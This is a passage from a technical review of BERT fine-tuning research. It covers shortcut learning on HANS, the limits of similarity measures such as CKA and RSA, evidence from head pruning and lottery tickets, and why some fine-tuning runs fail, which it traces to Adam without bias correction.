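|---|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken sequence of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced. The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| a complete clause or phrase of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

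The same BERT scored 84% on MNLI but 0% on HANS pairs in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". But a probe on Merchant and colleagues' MNLI network identified semantic roles with a score of 92.5, 0.4 below the pretrained network. The network therefore encodes who saw whom but doesn't use this to answer. The two results come from separate fine-tuning runs and different sentences, though the HANS sentences are so simple that their roles should be among the easiest to identify.

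McCoy and colleagues blame the training data more than the network. In MNLI's training set, the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong answer for 261, and a second shortcut based on negation explains about half of those 261. The truncation result fits this explanation, because a task that three layers can do nearly as well as twelve probably doesn't require much syntax.

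If the missing incentive is the problem, adding it should help. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to MNLI's training set, and BERT's accuracy rose to 100% for all three shortcuts. The extra pairs may have taught BERT to use syntax it already encoded, but they could also have taught it the syntax itself, since ESIM, a network whose only other training was on MNLI, also reached 100% with them.

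Leaving some templates out of the extra training data is a better test. McCoy and colleagues did this five times, leaving out six different templates each time. Across all 30, BERT's average accuracy on the missing templates was 64% and ESIM's was 53%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT did well on unfamiliar sentences with relative clauses, for example, where ESIM almost always took the shortcut. BERT's pretrained features probably helped, but it didn't learn a general rule, since it still got every passive sentence wrong when the extra training data contained no passives of that type.

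### How much evidence a feature needs

A fine-tuned model can rely on a shortcut even when the pre-trained network already encodes a more reliable feature. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) propose that this depends on how easy the feature is to extract compared with the shortcut, and on how often the shortcut fails in the training data.

They tested this by training text networks to recognize grammatical sentences. In one task, the reliable feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the sentence begins with a certain word, such as "often". The two always occurred together in the basic training set of 2,000 sentences. They then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the sentences with ones where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, and recorded the smallest share at which the network learned to rely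 on agreement.

They measured how easy each feature was to extract by its description length, the number of bits needed to send the feature's labels to a receiver in successive blocks. The receiver trains a classifier on the labels received so far and uses it to predict the next block, so the sender only has to send enough information to correct the predictions. An easy feature takes few bits because the classifier soon predicts well.

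Across 20 pairs of features and shortcuts, BERT needed fewer counterexamples to use the reliable feature the easier that feature was relative to the shortcut, with a rank correlation of −0.82. For T5, another pretrained text network, the correlation was −0.67. When the reliable feature was the easier of the two, the networks used it even without counterexamples.

HANS fits this pattern. Word overlap between two sentences is presumably much easier to extract than who did what to whom, and the 261 counterexamples in MNLI make up only 0.07% of its training pairs. The extra HANS-like pairs raise that share to about 3.6%. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) adds that pretraining can lead a network to rely on linguistic features over superficial ones, but that this takes far more pretraining data than learning to encode them.

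However, Lovering and colleagues trained all of the network's weights when they measured description length, so their measure describes how fast fine-tuning learns a feature, not what the frozen activations encode. This makes it less surprising that the features a network learns quickly in one fine-tuning run are also the ones it uses in another. Lovering and colleagues also note that they haven't shown the relationship to be causal, which would require making a feature easier to extract and then checking whether the network uses it more.

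Given these results, testing the reweighting account requires checking whether the model uses its old features, as well as whether they survive. A fine-tuned BERT can keep nearly all its syntactic information and solve the task without using it, so probe scores alone can't show reuse.

### What similarity scores miss

The layer-by-layer comparison has a different weakness, because how far a similarity score falls is not a reliable measure of how much the change matters.

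Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested for missed changes by deleting principal components of the activations in BERT's last layer. These components are the independent directions along which the activations vary, and those with the least variation were deleted first. They counted a change as detected once the score showed a larger difference than it shows between two BERTs pretrained from different random starts. As they deleted components, they tracked a linear probe's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of a sentence, which started at 80%.

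| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| Weighted CCA | 55% | 75% |

Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Guessing would give the probe 50% accuracy, so CKA did not detect the loss of more than half of the probe's accuracy above chance.

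The reason is that CKA depends mostly on the largest components. If two networks share the same components, with sizes $a_i$ in one and $b_i$ in the other, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i a_i^2 b_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^4}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^4}}.$$

Suppose that a layer has four components of sizes 10, 3, 3 and 3, and that fine-tuning removes the last three, which carry 21% of the variance. The CKA between the original and fine-tuned layers is still 10,000/(101.2 × 100), or 0.99. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) points out that CKA involves an extra squaring step, which greatly increases the weight of large components.

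CCA has the opposite fault. By its measure, layer 7 of one BERT was closer to every other layer of its own network than to layer 7 of a BERT pretrained from a different random initialization.

*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) criticizes CKA for changing too easily. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a simple case in which two sets of activations are identical except that a single input has been moved far away in one of them. CKA can then fall almost to zero because that input dominates the sums in CKA, even though the classes remain just as easy to separate. With 1,000 inputs spread evenly over 100 directions, the score approaches $\sqrt{100}/1000$, or 0.01, as the input moves further away.

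Merchant and colleagues used RSA with cosine similarity, so not all of this criticism applies to them. Moving one of their 5,000 tokens would affect only one pair in 2,500, and a cosine can't exceed 1 however far the token moves. But like CKA, this form of RSA depends mostly on large components. Unlike CKA, it also fails to subtract each neuron's mean. In the earlier example with three X-rays, adding 5 to the second neuron's activation for every image lowers the RSA score from 1 to −0.44. CKA would stay at 1, and the next layer could cancel the shift completely by changing its biases.

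Similarity scores still contain some information about what networks do. Ding and colleagues compared 100 copies of BERT that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning on MNLI. The copies did about equally well on MNLI, but their accuracy on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. Copies whose activations were more similar to those of the best copy tended to be more accurate on these pairs, with rank correlations of 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for weighted CCA. On two other difficult test sets, where the pretraining seeds differed too, no measure's correlation reached 0.25. Correlations like these are strong enough to reveal a trend among a hundred networks, but too weak to establish whether a particular layer has kept its function.

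The range on HANS also bears on whether fine-tuned networks use BERT's linguistic features. All 100 copies started with the same pretrained features and trained on the same data, so chance alone can affect how much a fine-tuned network relies on a shortcut.

### Conclusions that rest on ablations

Freezing and truncation measure task performance directly, so their results hold even if RSA is unreliable. They show that MNLI and SQuAD require changes only in BERT's upper layers, that parsing also requires changes in lower layers, and that a few layers are enough for most of the performance on MNLI. Houlsby and colleagues similarly found that removing the adapters from BERT's lowest five layers had little effect on MNLI performance. The later practice of resetting BERT's top layers to random weights before fine-tuning also supports these results.

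These ablations show what fine-tuning needs to change, but it may change more than that when every layer is free to train. The claim that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes the lower layers therefore still depends on RSA. Putting the pretrained lower layers back into a fully fine-tuned BERT, as Neyshabur and colleagues did with image networks, would test this claim without a similarity score. The evidence that linguistic features survive comes from probes, so doubts about RSA don't affect it.

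Merchant and colleagues also found, using RSA alone, that fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD changed the activations for text from the same dataset much more than those for Wikipedia sentences. The trend was similar for single sentences from MNLI and single questions from SQuAD, so the format of the inputs didn't cause the difference. They used text that the network hadn't seen in fine-tuning, so the difference wasn't limited to memorized examples. Kumar and colleagues later measured the same pattern in image networks and explained it as feature distortion.

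But RSA scores on different kinds of text aren't strictly comparable. Suppose the cosines between pairs of tokens have a standard deviation of 0.2 on Wikipedia and 0.1 on MNLI, perhaps because Wikipedia's subjects are more varied. If fine-tuning adds changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the cosines in each dataset, and these changes are unrelated to the original cosines, the RSA score is 0.89 on Wikipedia and 0.71 on MNLI, even though the changes are equally large. Merchant and colleagues don't report how much the cosines vary in each dataset, so some of the difference could come from the texts. Wikipedia was also part of BERT's pretraining data, and the activations for text new to both stages of training might change more.

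## Does fine-tuned BERT depend on particular heads or weights?

Freezing and removing layers showed roughly where BERT has to change for a new task. If the reweighting account is right and fine-tuning selects mechanisms that BERT already has, a fine-tuned BERT should also depend on an identifiable part of the pretrained model. It should fail without that part, and a second fine-tuning run on the same task should select the same part. Researchers tested these predictions by removing attention heads, feedforward blocks and individual weights.

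### Removing attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, fine-tuned BERT-Base on MNLI and gave each of its 144 attention heads a switch, $\xi_h$ for head $h$, so that each layer's attention step computes

$$\sum_{h=1}^{12} \xi_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x),$$

where $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output. Setting $\xi_h$ to 0 removes the head from the finished network, with no retraining.

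Removing one head at a time usually made little difference, and sometimes raised accuracy. Michel and colleagues then kept only the best head in one layer and left the other layers whole. Whichever layer they chose, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The same test showed a strong dependence in a translation network. Leaving a single head in its last layer of attention to the source sentence lowered its score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by 13.6 points from 36.

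The number of heads a layer needs seems to depend on the task. *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* (2026) tests a six-layer BERT without fine-tuning and finds that single heads in the last layer predict tokens much less accurately than all twelve together.

Removing heads from one layer at a time can miss heads that back each other up. Suppose two heads in different layers both detect negation, and the network needs only one of them. Removing either changes nothing, but removing both causes errors. Michel and colleagues therefore also removed heads from the whole network at once, in order of an importance score:

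$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|.$$

Here $L(x)$ is the loss on example $x$, and the score estimates how much the loss would change if the switch moved slightly. For example, if a head's output on $x$ is (0.5, −1) and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output is (0.2, 0.3), their dot product is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and $x$ contributes the absolute value, 0.2, to the average. Without the absolute value, examples that the head helps and examples that it harms would cancel out. Scoring all 144 heads takes one forward and one backward pass through the data.

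On MNLI, 40% of the heads could be removed before accuracy noticeably fell. The figure was about 50% on MRPC and on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical), and 60% on SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews). Removing more made performance drop sharply. So fine-tuned BERT depends on a large group of heads, but on hardly any single one. On MNLI that group contains about 86 heads, which is a lot for a supposedly selected mechanism. The score also can't fully account for backups, because each of two interchangeable heads can look unimportant while the other is present.

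Some evidence suggests that the important heads stay the same across datasets. MNLI has a second test set with other kinds of text, and the effects of removing each head on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5. Both tests used the same fine-tuned network, though, so they don't show whether another fine-tuning run would rely on the same heads. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) reports that the importance of BERT's heads correlates strongly between datasets for similar tasks.

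### Attention maps before and after fine-tuning

In 2019, Olga Kovaleva and colleagues disabled attention in particular heads of fine-tuned BERTs. Disabling some heads improved performance over the ordinary fine-tuned network, and the effect of a head varied from task to task. They also compared attention maps, which show how much each token draws from every other token. Most maps fell into a few types, including diagonal maps, where each token draws mainly from its neighbours, and vertical maps, where all tokens draw from punctuation or special tokens such as CLS. The same types recurred in many heads, which Kovaleva and colleagues took as a sign that BERT has more heads than it needs.

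Fine-tuning changed these patterns little, and Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) later confirmed this result in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*. The reweighting account predicts this, but attention maps are a weak test of that account because they show which tokens a head draws from, not what information it takes from them. In *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) measured how far each weight matrix moved during fine-tuning. The matrices that determine what a head passes on, which attention maps don't show, changed considerably more than the query and key matrices that determine the maps.

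### Train, prune, rewind, retrain

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis suggested a different method. It holds that a large, randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that could match the full network's accuracy if trained alone from the same starting weights. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020), Chen, Frankle and colleagues looked for winning tickets in BERT, using the pretrained weights as the starting weights.

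1. Fine-tune the whole network on a task.
2. Remove the 10% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
3. Rewind the surviving weights to their pretrained values.
4. Fine-tune the surviving weights, and return to step 2 until the network reaches the chosen sparsity (the share of weights removed).
5. Rewind once more, fine-tune the final subnetwork, and compare it with a fully fine-tuned BERT.

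The table gives the highest sparsity at which the subnetwork matched full BERT to within a standard deviation. The last three columns are controls at the same sparsity. One keeps a random selection of pretrained weights. The other two keep the subnetwork's positions but fill them with either shuffled pretrained weights or random values. QNLI is the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, and WNLI is a small set of pronoun puzzles. For CoLA and STS-B, the score is a correlation times 100, so guessing gives about 0.

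| Task | Weights removed | Full BERT | Ticket | Random selection | Shuffled values | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 79.2 | 77.0 |
| WNLI | 90% | 54.9 | 54.9 | 53.5 | 53.3 | 53.5 |
| MNLI | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 70.1 | 61.0 |
| QNLI | 70% | 89.1 | 88.9 | 61.9 | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| Hidden words | 70% | 63.5 | 63.2 | 32.3 | 42.3 | 14.4 |
| RTE | 60% | 66.2 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 52.7 | 54.5 |
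| SST-2 | 60% | 92.1 | 91.9 | 83.1 | 82.6 | 80.2 |
| STS-B | 50% | 88.4 | 88.2 | 21.0 | 19.6 | 9.2 |
| MRPC | 50% | 85.2 | 84.9 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 68.4 |
| CoLA | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| SQuAD | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 24.2 | 18.6 |

The WNLI result is uninformative because always giving the most common answer scores 56%. The other figures depend on how strict the comparison is. If the ticket must perform at least as well as full BERT on average, the sparsity falls from 90% to 70% on QQP and from 40% to 20% on SQuAD.

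The controls are better evidence for selection than the head-removal experiments. A ticket depends on both the right positions and the pretrained values in them. With random values, it scored 22 points lower on MNLI and 28 lower on QNLI. Shuffling the pretrained values, which preserves only each layer's weight statistics, recovered 9 of those points on MNLI and less than 2 on QNLI. Starting with those statistics could explain part of the MNLI result, but very little of the QNLI result.

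However, even at 70% sparsity, a winning ticket has tens of millions of weights, and all of them can change when it is retrained. Finding one therefore falls far short of identifying a reused mechanism.

### Which tickets transfer

Chen and colleagues pruned BERT to 70% sparsity on each of the 11 tasks and retrained each subnetwork on the others. Only three of the tasks produced subnetworks that worked on more than two other tasks. Similarity between tasks made no visible difference to transfer, although one would expect it to if each task selected its own mechanism. Subnetworks from tasks with more training data tended to transfer to more tasks. MNLI's transferred to four other tasks and SQuAD's to three, while MRPC's transferred to one and WNLI's to none.

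The subnetwork found by pruning BERT on its pretraining task, predicting hidden words, transferred best. On every task, it did at least as well as the subnetwork found for that task. Chen and colleagues call it "universal", but this comparison makes it look better than it is, because 70% sparsity is too high for many tasks. On CoLA, the universal subnetwork scored 46.7, compared with 39.4 for CoLA's own subnetwork and 54.5 for full BERT.

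Pruning BERT without any examples from the task gave a subnetwork at least as good as the one found by pruning with them. Subnetworks from different fine-tuning tasks also shared more than 90% of their pruned weights. These results make it harder to argue that pruning finds the part of BERT that a task selects.

The likely reason is that the method removes the smallest weights, and fine-tuning changes weights so little that the smallest are mostly the same ones before and after. Tickets would then mostly reflect which weights pretraining made large. Consistent with this, pruning the pretrained weights without any fine-tuning gave a subnetwork that transferred about as well as SQuAD's. *Compressing BERT* (Gordon, Duh and Andrews, 2020) likewise found that fine-tuning on a task doesn't make BERT easier to prune, and concluded that one can prune it once rather than separately for each task.

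Chen and colleagues were surprised that such similar subnetworks transferred so poorly, but the subnetworks overlap less than it sounds. If two subnetworks each lack 70% of the weights, and the weights missing from both make up 90% of those missing from either, then about an eighth of the weights each one keeps are missing from the other.

### Good, random and bad subnetworks

Prasanna and colleagues tested whether the parts of BERT that pruning removes could perform a task as well as the parts it keeps. They fine-tuned BERT-Base on nine tasks, with five random seeds each, then removed the least important heads and feedforward blocks while the network kept at least 90% of its full score. The remaining parts formed the "good" subnetwork. They also built a random subnetwork of the same size and a "bad" one, made of the removed parts plus enough of the remaining ones to reach that size. They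 did the same with individual weights, removing the smallest first. They then reset each subnetwork to its pretrained weights and fine-tuned it again. The scores below are out of 100.

| Task | Full BERT | Heads and blocks: good | random | bad | Single weights: good | random | bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84 | 80 | 79 | 80 | 84 | 76 | 62 |
| SST-2 | 93 | 87 | 89 | 86 | 92 | 83 | 82 |
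| QNLI | 92 | 89 | 84 | 77 | 91 | 81 | 61 |
| STS-B | 89 | 75 | 79 | 61 | 88 | 24 | 8 |

On MNLI, the least important heads and blocks learned the task as well as the most important ones. They needed their pretrained weights to do so, since a randomly initialized BERT of the same size scored only 63. Useful pretrained features must therefore be spread widely through the network. This redundancy is a serious objection to selection accounts. A network may well come to rely on certain heads during fine-tuning, but if other heads could have worked equally well, we can infer little about what BERT learned in pretraining from which heads it uses.

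Before retraining, the good subnetwork scored 76 on MNLI and the bad one 60, so the fine-tuned network did rely more on the good one. Retraining shows only that the network could have learned to rely on other parts, so the objection doesn't apply to what an already fine-tuned network depends on.

The bad subnetworks also include parts of the good ones. If 60% of the network survives pruning, the bad subnetwork consists of the other 40% plus 20% from the survivors, so a third of it is "good". Prasanna and colleagues avoided this overlap in a smaller experiment that kept only the "super-survivors", the heads and blocks that survived with all five seeds, which held between 10% and 30% of the weights. They report that bad and random subnetworks of this size did nearly as well as the good ones on six of the nine tasks.

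That count overstates the redundancy, because on three of the six tasks (MRPC, RTE and WNLI) even the good subnetwork scored within three points of always giving the most common answer. The bad subnetworks did match the good ones on MNLI, QQP and SST-2, but they were far behind on the remaining three tasks, with 57 against 83 on QNLI, 13 against 49 on CoLA and 13 against 80 on STS-B. Particular parts of BERT therefore seem to matter for some tasks and not for others. *Know What You Don't Need* (2020) also found that some heads matter. Removing random heads before fine-tuning consistently lowered average performance, and the size of the loss depended on which heads were removed.

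When pruning removed individual weights instead of whole heads, the bad subnetworks did much worse. This is probably due more to the pruning method than to selection. Removing whole heads leaves the others intact, but removing BERT's largest weights damages every head.

### Different seeds, different heads

The surviving heads varied a lot between seeds. Prasanna and colleagues measured the agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance, and found values between 0.15 and 0.32. If half of the heads survive each run, two runs agree on about 58% to 66% of the heads, compared with 50% by chance. At the start, these runs differed only in the random values of the new output layer, which can also make a run fail completely.

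Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so small random differences between runs could decide which were removed first. Rankings of interchangeable heads would be expected to show low agreement between runs, even if a few other heads matter in every run. *Picking the Underused Heads* (2023) reports a similar pattern in BART, a related network that can also generate text. The importance rankings of BART's heads changed with the seed and the learning rate, but some heads ranked consistently high or low.

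Prasanna and colleagues also checked whether the super-survivor heads were the most likely to encode linguistic relations. They trained an image classifier to sort attention maps into Kovaleva's types and counted only irregular maps as possibly linguistic. Being a super-survivor was practically unrelated to having such maps (the correlation was 0.015). They conclude that BERT may succeed more because its pretrained weights are easy to train from than because it has specific linguistic knowledge, which is close to the better-start view.

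The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Many grammatical relations hold between neighbouring words, such as "the" and "doctor", and a head that tracks them would have a diagonal attention map, which the test doesn't count. Linguistic information may also lie in combinations of heads. Still, the result is evidence against the simple view that each task depends on a few recognizable syntax heads. The overlap between tasks is also evidence against it, since MRPC shares fewer of its surviving heads with QQP, the other paraphrase task, than with MNLI.

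### Learning a task by deleting weights

Radiya-Dixit and Wang ran the most direct test of selection. Apart from training a new output layer, they allowed fine-tuning to do nothing except set pretrained weights to zero:

$$\theta = \tilde\theta \odot \mu, \qquad \mu_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ holds the pretrained weights, and the mask $\mu$ determines which of them are kept. Training adjusts the probability of keeping each weight. On MNLI, BERT reached 81.5% accuracy with 12.9% of its weights deleted, compared with 84.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. On RTE, it scored 68.8% with only 1% deleted, compared with 67.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. These percentages of deleted weights don't show how much change each task requires, because the number of deleted weights grew with the number of training steps.

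Pretraining was essential, since shuffling the pretrained weights lowered the MRPC score from 91.3 to 81.2, exactly the score for calling every pair a paraphrase. The method also did more than remove unimportant weights, since the weights it deleted for MNLI were on average about ten times as large as the smallest ones. *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reported similar results on 11 tasks. On part-of-speech tagging, for example, masking and fine-tuning both reached 97.7%. The clearest failure was RoBERTa on RTE, where masking reached 69.2% and fine-tuning 78.2%.

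Deleting weights can create new features, so success with a mask does not show that fine-tuning only selects features the pretrained model already has. For example, deleting the negative weights from the vertical-edge filter with rows of −1, 0, 1 leaves a filter that responds to brightness on the right, with or without an edge. Success with a mask does show that good solutions lie near the pretrained weights, much as a low intrinsic dimension does.

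The selection was also not unique, since Zhao and colleagues found that different seeds gave different masks with similar accuracy. Radiya-Dixit and Wang compared the masks for different tasks and found hardly more overlap than chance would produce, whereas Chen and colleagues' tickets had over 90% of their pruned weights in common. Both methods started from the same kind of pretrained network, but Chen and colleagues' method deletes small weights, while Radiya-Dixit and Wang's deletes many large ones. Overlap between masks therefore depends heavily on the method and is poor evidence either for or against a shared mechanism. The same caution applies to the sparse weight changes that reinforcement learning makes in large language models.

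### Testing a named circuit

These experiments support a broad form of selection, in which fine-tuning draws on pretrained features that random weights lack. They don't support the claim that a task reuses one particular circuit, meaning a set of heads and neurons that together carry out a computation, because each experiment identifies a subnetwork only after fine-tuning and then tests whether it differs from other subnetworks.

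A better experiment would first identify a candidate in the pretrained network, such as the heads that track who did what to whom, and then fine-tune BERT many times, with different seeds, on a task that requires this information. Ordinary MNLI would be a poor choice because models can solve so much of it using word overlap, but MNLI with added HANS-like pairs would be suitable.

In each fine-tuned network, one would remove the candidate circuit without retraining and compare the damage with that from removing random sets of the same number of heads. One would also restore the candidate's pretrained weights, as Neyshabur and colleagues did with layers of image networks. If removing the candidate does far more damage than removing random heads in nearly every run, and restoring the old weights does little, the fine-tuned networks are reusing that circuit. If removal does damage only in some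 runs, several mechanisms are available, and the seed determines which one the network uses. If removal never matters, one would have to remove the candidate together with its likely backups before ruling out reuse.

Removing the candidate heads or weights before fine-tuning would show whether BERT can learn the task without them. Accuracy on the training task is not enough, because the good and bad subnetworks that both scored 80 on MNLI may have solved it in different ways. Testing them on HANS would have shown whether one relied on syntax more than the other.

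## Do unstable BERT runs fail because of forgetting?

The random seed affects which of BERT's heads a fine-tuned network relies on, and in BERT-Large it can also determine whether the network learns the task. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-Large 2,100 times on four tasks, varying only the seeds. Some runs did no better than always giving the most common answer.

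If fine-tuning had erased what BERT learned in pretraining, these runs would be an extreme case of damage to pretrained features. Lee, Cho and Kang (2019) suspected something like this in *Mixout*, and their method of keeping weights near their pretrained values reduced the number of runs that ended at chance. The competing explanation is that the training procedure was badly set up, so the network couldn't learn the new task even with its pretrained features intact. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) still lists both explanations.

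### One network, 2,100 runs

Dodge and colleagues set the head's starting values with one seed and the order of the training examples with another. They ran all 625 combinations of 25 head seeds and 25 order seeds on RTE, MRPC and CoLA, and 225 combinations on SST-2. The head has only 2,048 of the network's 340 million weights.

On RTE, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 points over all runs. Fixing either seed lowered this only to about 6.6 points, so the two seeds mattered about equally. On SST-2, which has 67,000 training examples compared with RTE's 2,500, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. The best RTE run reached 77.3%, about 7 points above earlier published results for the same network. A comparison between two networks can therefore depend on how many runs each one had.

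One head seed ranked first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST-2. Some seed would rank in the top three on all four tasks by chance in only about one in 200 such studies, so some random heads are probably better starting points than others. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found no seed that was better across tasks, but it compared only five seeds.

### Failed runs never learn the task

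In *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) found that the training loss of failed runs on RTE stayed close to 0.69 throughout. This is −ln(1/2), the loss of a network that gives both answers a probability of 50%. Catastrophic forgetting normally means that a network loses an old ability while learning a new one, but these networks did not learn the new task.

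The failed runs had still forgotten something, because they predicted hidden words in Wikipedia text much worse than the pretrained BERT did. To find where the forgetting occurred, Mosbach and colleagues put pretrained layers back into the fine-tuned networks one at a time, starting from the top. Restoring around 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the ability. Three successful runs showed the same pattern, but their predictions had worsened much less, so some forgetting also occurs when fine-tuning works.

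The failed runs did forget more, but the gradients suggest that the failure caused the severe forgetting. In a failed run, the gradients were close to zero in the lower layers but remained large in the head and in the pooler, a layer that processes the CLS activations just before the head. The top of the network therefore kept changing without improving its answers, which would damage the network's ability to predict hidden words. In a successful run, the gradients were also small for the first 70 steps, but by the end they had grown to nearly a hundred times the size of those in the failed run.

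The layer swaps also support Merchant and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning changes BERT's lower layers little. Even in failed runs, about 14 fine-tuned layers still worked with the pretrained layers above them. This evidence doesn't depend on a similarity score, but it comes from six runs on one small dataset and tests only the prediction of hidden words.

Mosbach and colleagues also mapped the training loss between the weights of a failed run and those of a successful one, and found a barrier of higher loss between them. Juneja and colleagues later found barriers between some pairs of fine-tuned text classifiers.

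### Training steps and training examples

Researchers had most often blamed the failures on small datasets, but three passes through a small dataset also give the network very few training steps. To separate the two possible causes, Mosbach and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each of several larger datasets and trained either for the usual three passes or for as many steps as three passes through the full dataset would take. The table shows the results over 25 seeds for SciTail, a set of sentence pairs drawn from science questions.

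| Training examples | Passes | Steps (approximate) | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,596 | 3 | 4,400 | 95.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 190 | 69.8 | 17.9 |
| 1,000 | 71 | 4,400 | 87.5 | 0.9 |

With the extra steps, no runs failed on MRPC or QNLI and one failed on CoLA, about the same as with the full datasets. Training on fewer examples still lowered accuracy because the network had less to generalize from, but it didn't make runs fail.

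Training for more steps also lengthens warm-up, the period when the learning rate rises from zero to its peak. BERT's usual schedule uses the first 10% of steps for warm-up, which is about 19 steps in the short SciTail run and 440 in the long one. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the network needed more time to learn or smaller updates at the beginning.

### Adam without its bias correction

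Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, found a reason why the first steps were too large. BERT's developers had used a modified version of Adam, the standard method for turning gradients into weight changes. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient $g_t$ and another of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

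The usual settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. The weight then moves by the learning rate times $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$. Both averages start at zero, so at first they are too low. Standard Adam corrects this bias by dividing $m_t$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $v_t$ by $1-\beta_2^t$, which multiplies each step by

$$\rho_t = \frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}.$$

BERT's version of Adam omitted this correction. At step 1, $\rho_t$ is $\sqrt{0.001}/0.1$, or 0.316, so the uncorrected step is 3.2 times as long as the corrected one. The ratio is again 3.2 at step 100, where $\rho_t$ is 0.309, but it is larger in between. The last column gives the learning rate at which corrected Adam would match the step length of uncorrected Adam with a learning rate of 0.00002.

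| Step | $\rho_t$ | Uncorrected step is too long by a factor of | Equivalent learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.316 | 3.2 | 0.000063 |
| 12 | 0.152 | 6.6 | 0.000131 |
| 100 | 0.309 | 3.2 | 0.000065 |
| 1,000 | 0.795 | 1.3 | 0.000025 |

Warm-up makes the very first steps harmless because it keeps the learning rate close to zero. But in Zhang and colleagues' setup, a run on RTE has only about 230 steps, so warm-up ends around step 23, when the uncorrected steps are still six times too long. On the full MNLI dataset, warm-up lasts about 3,700 steps, and by then the uncorrected steps are less than 2% too long.

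The results fit this calculation. Without the correction, 24 of 50 runs on RTE had an accuracy below 55%, close to guessing. Adding the correction greatly reduced the variation between runs on RTE and three other small datasets. On the full MNLI, accuracy was about the same without the correction (87.0%) and with it (86.9%).

The correction isn't essential in itself. In *Simplifying Adam*, Laing and Orvieto (2025) trained a small language model from scratch with and without it. Both versions performed equally well with warm-up and a well-chosen learning rate, although the uncorrected one was more sensitive to the learning rate at the usual settings. Laing and Orvieto conclude that the correction works as a hidden learning-rate schedule. Mosbach and colleagues likewise found that training for longer with a smaller learning rate made BERT stable without the correction.

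For small datasets, Mosbach and colleagues recommend using Adam with bias correction and training for 20 passes through the data instead of 3. In their recipe, the learning rate rises to 0.00002 over the first 10% of steps, then falls linearly to zero. The table compares this recipe with the original one over 25 seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Task | Original recipe | New recipe |
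|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
| MRPC | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

The original average on RTE is even lower than the 53% one gets by always choosing the more common answer.

The remaining variation has a different cause, since runs with almost the same training loss still differ in accuracy on new examples. Networks with similar accuracy can also behave differently, as with the 100 copies of BERT that were about equally good on MNLI but not on HANS. Two networks that each score 67% on a two-way task could disagree on up to 66% of the examples. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, found that measures of instability don't always agree, and that they differ more when the networks are more stable.

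### Gradients that cancel

The 2020 recommendations don't prevent every failure. When Bui and Wang (2026) applied them to RoBERTa-Large in *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, accuracy on RTE still had a standard deviation of 15.4 points across ten seeds.

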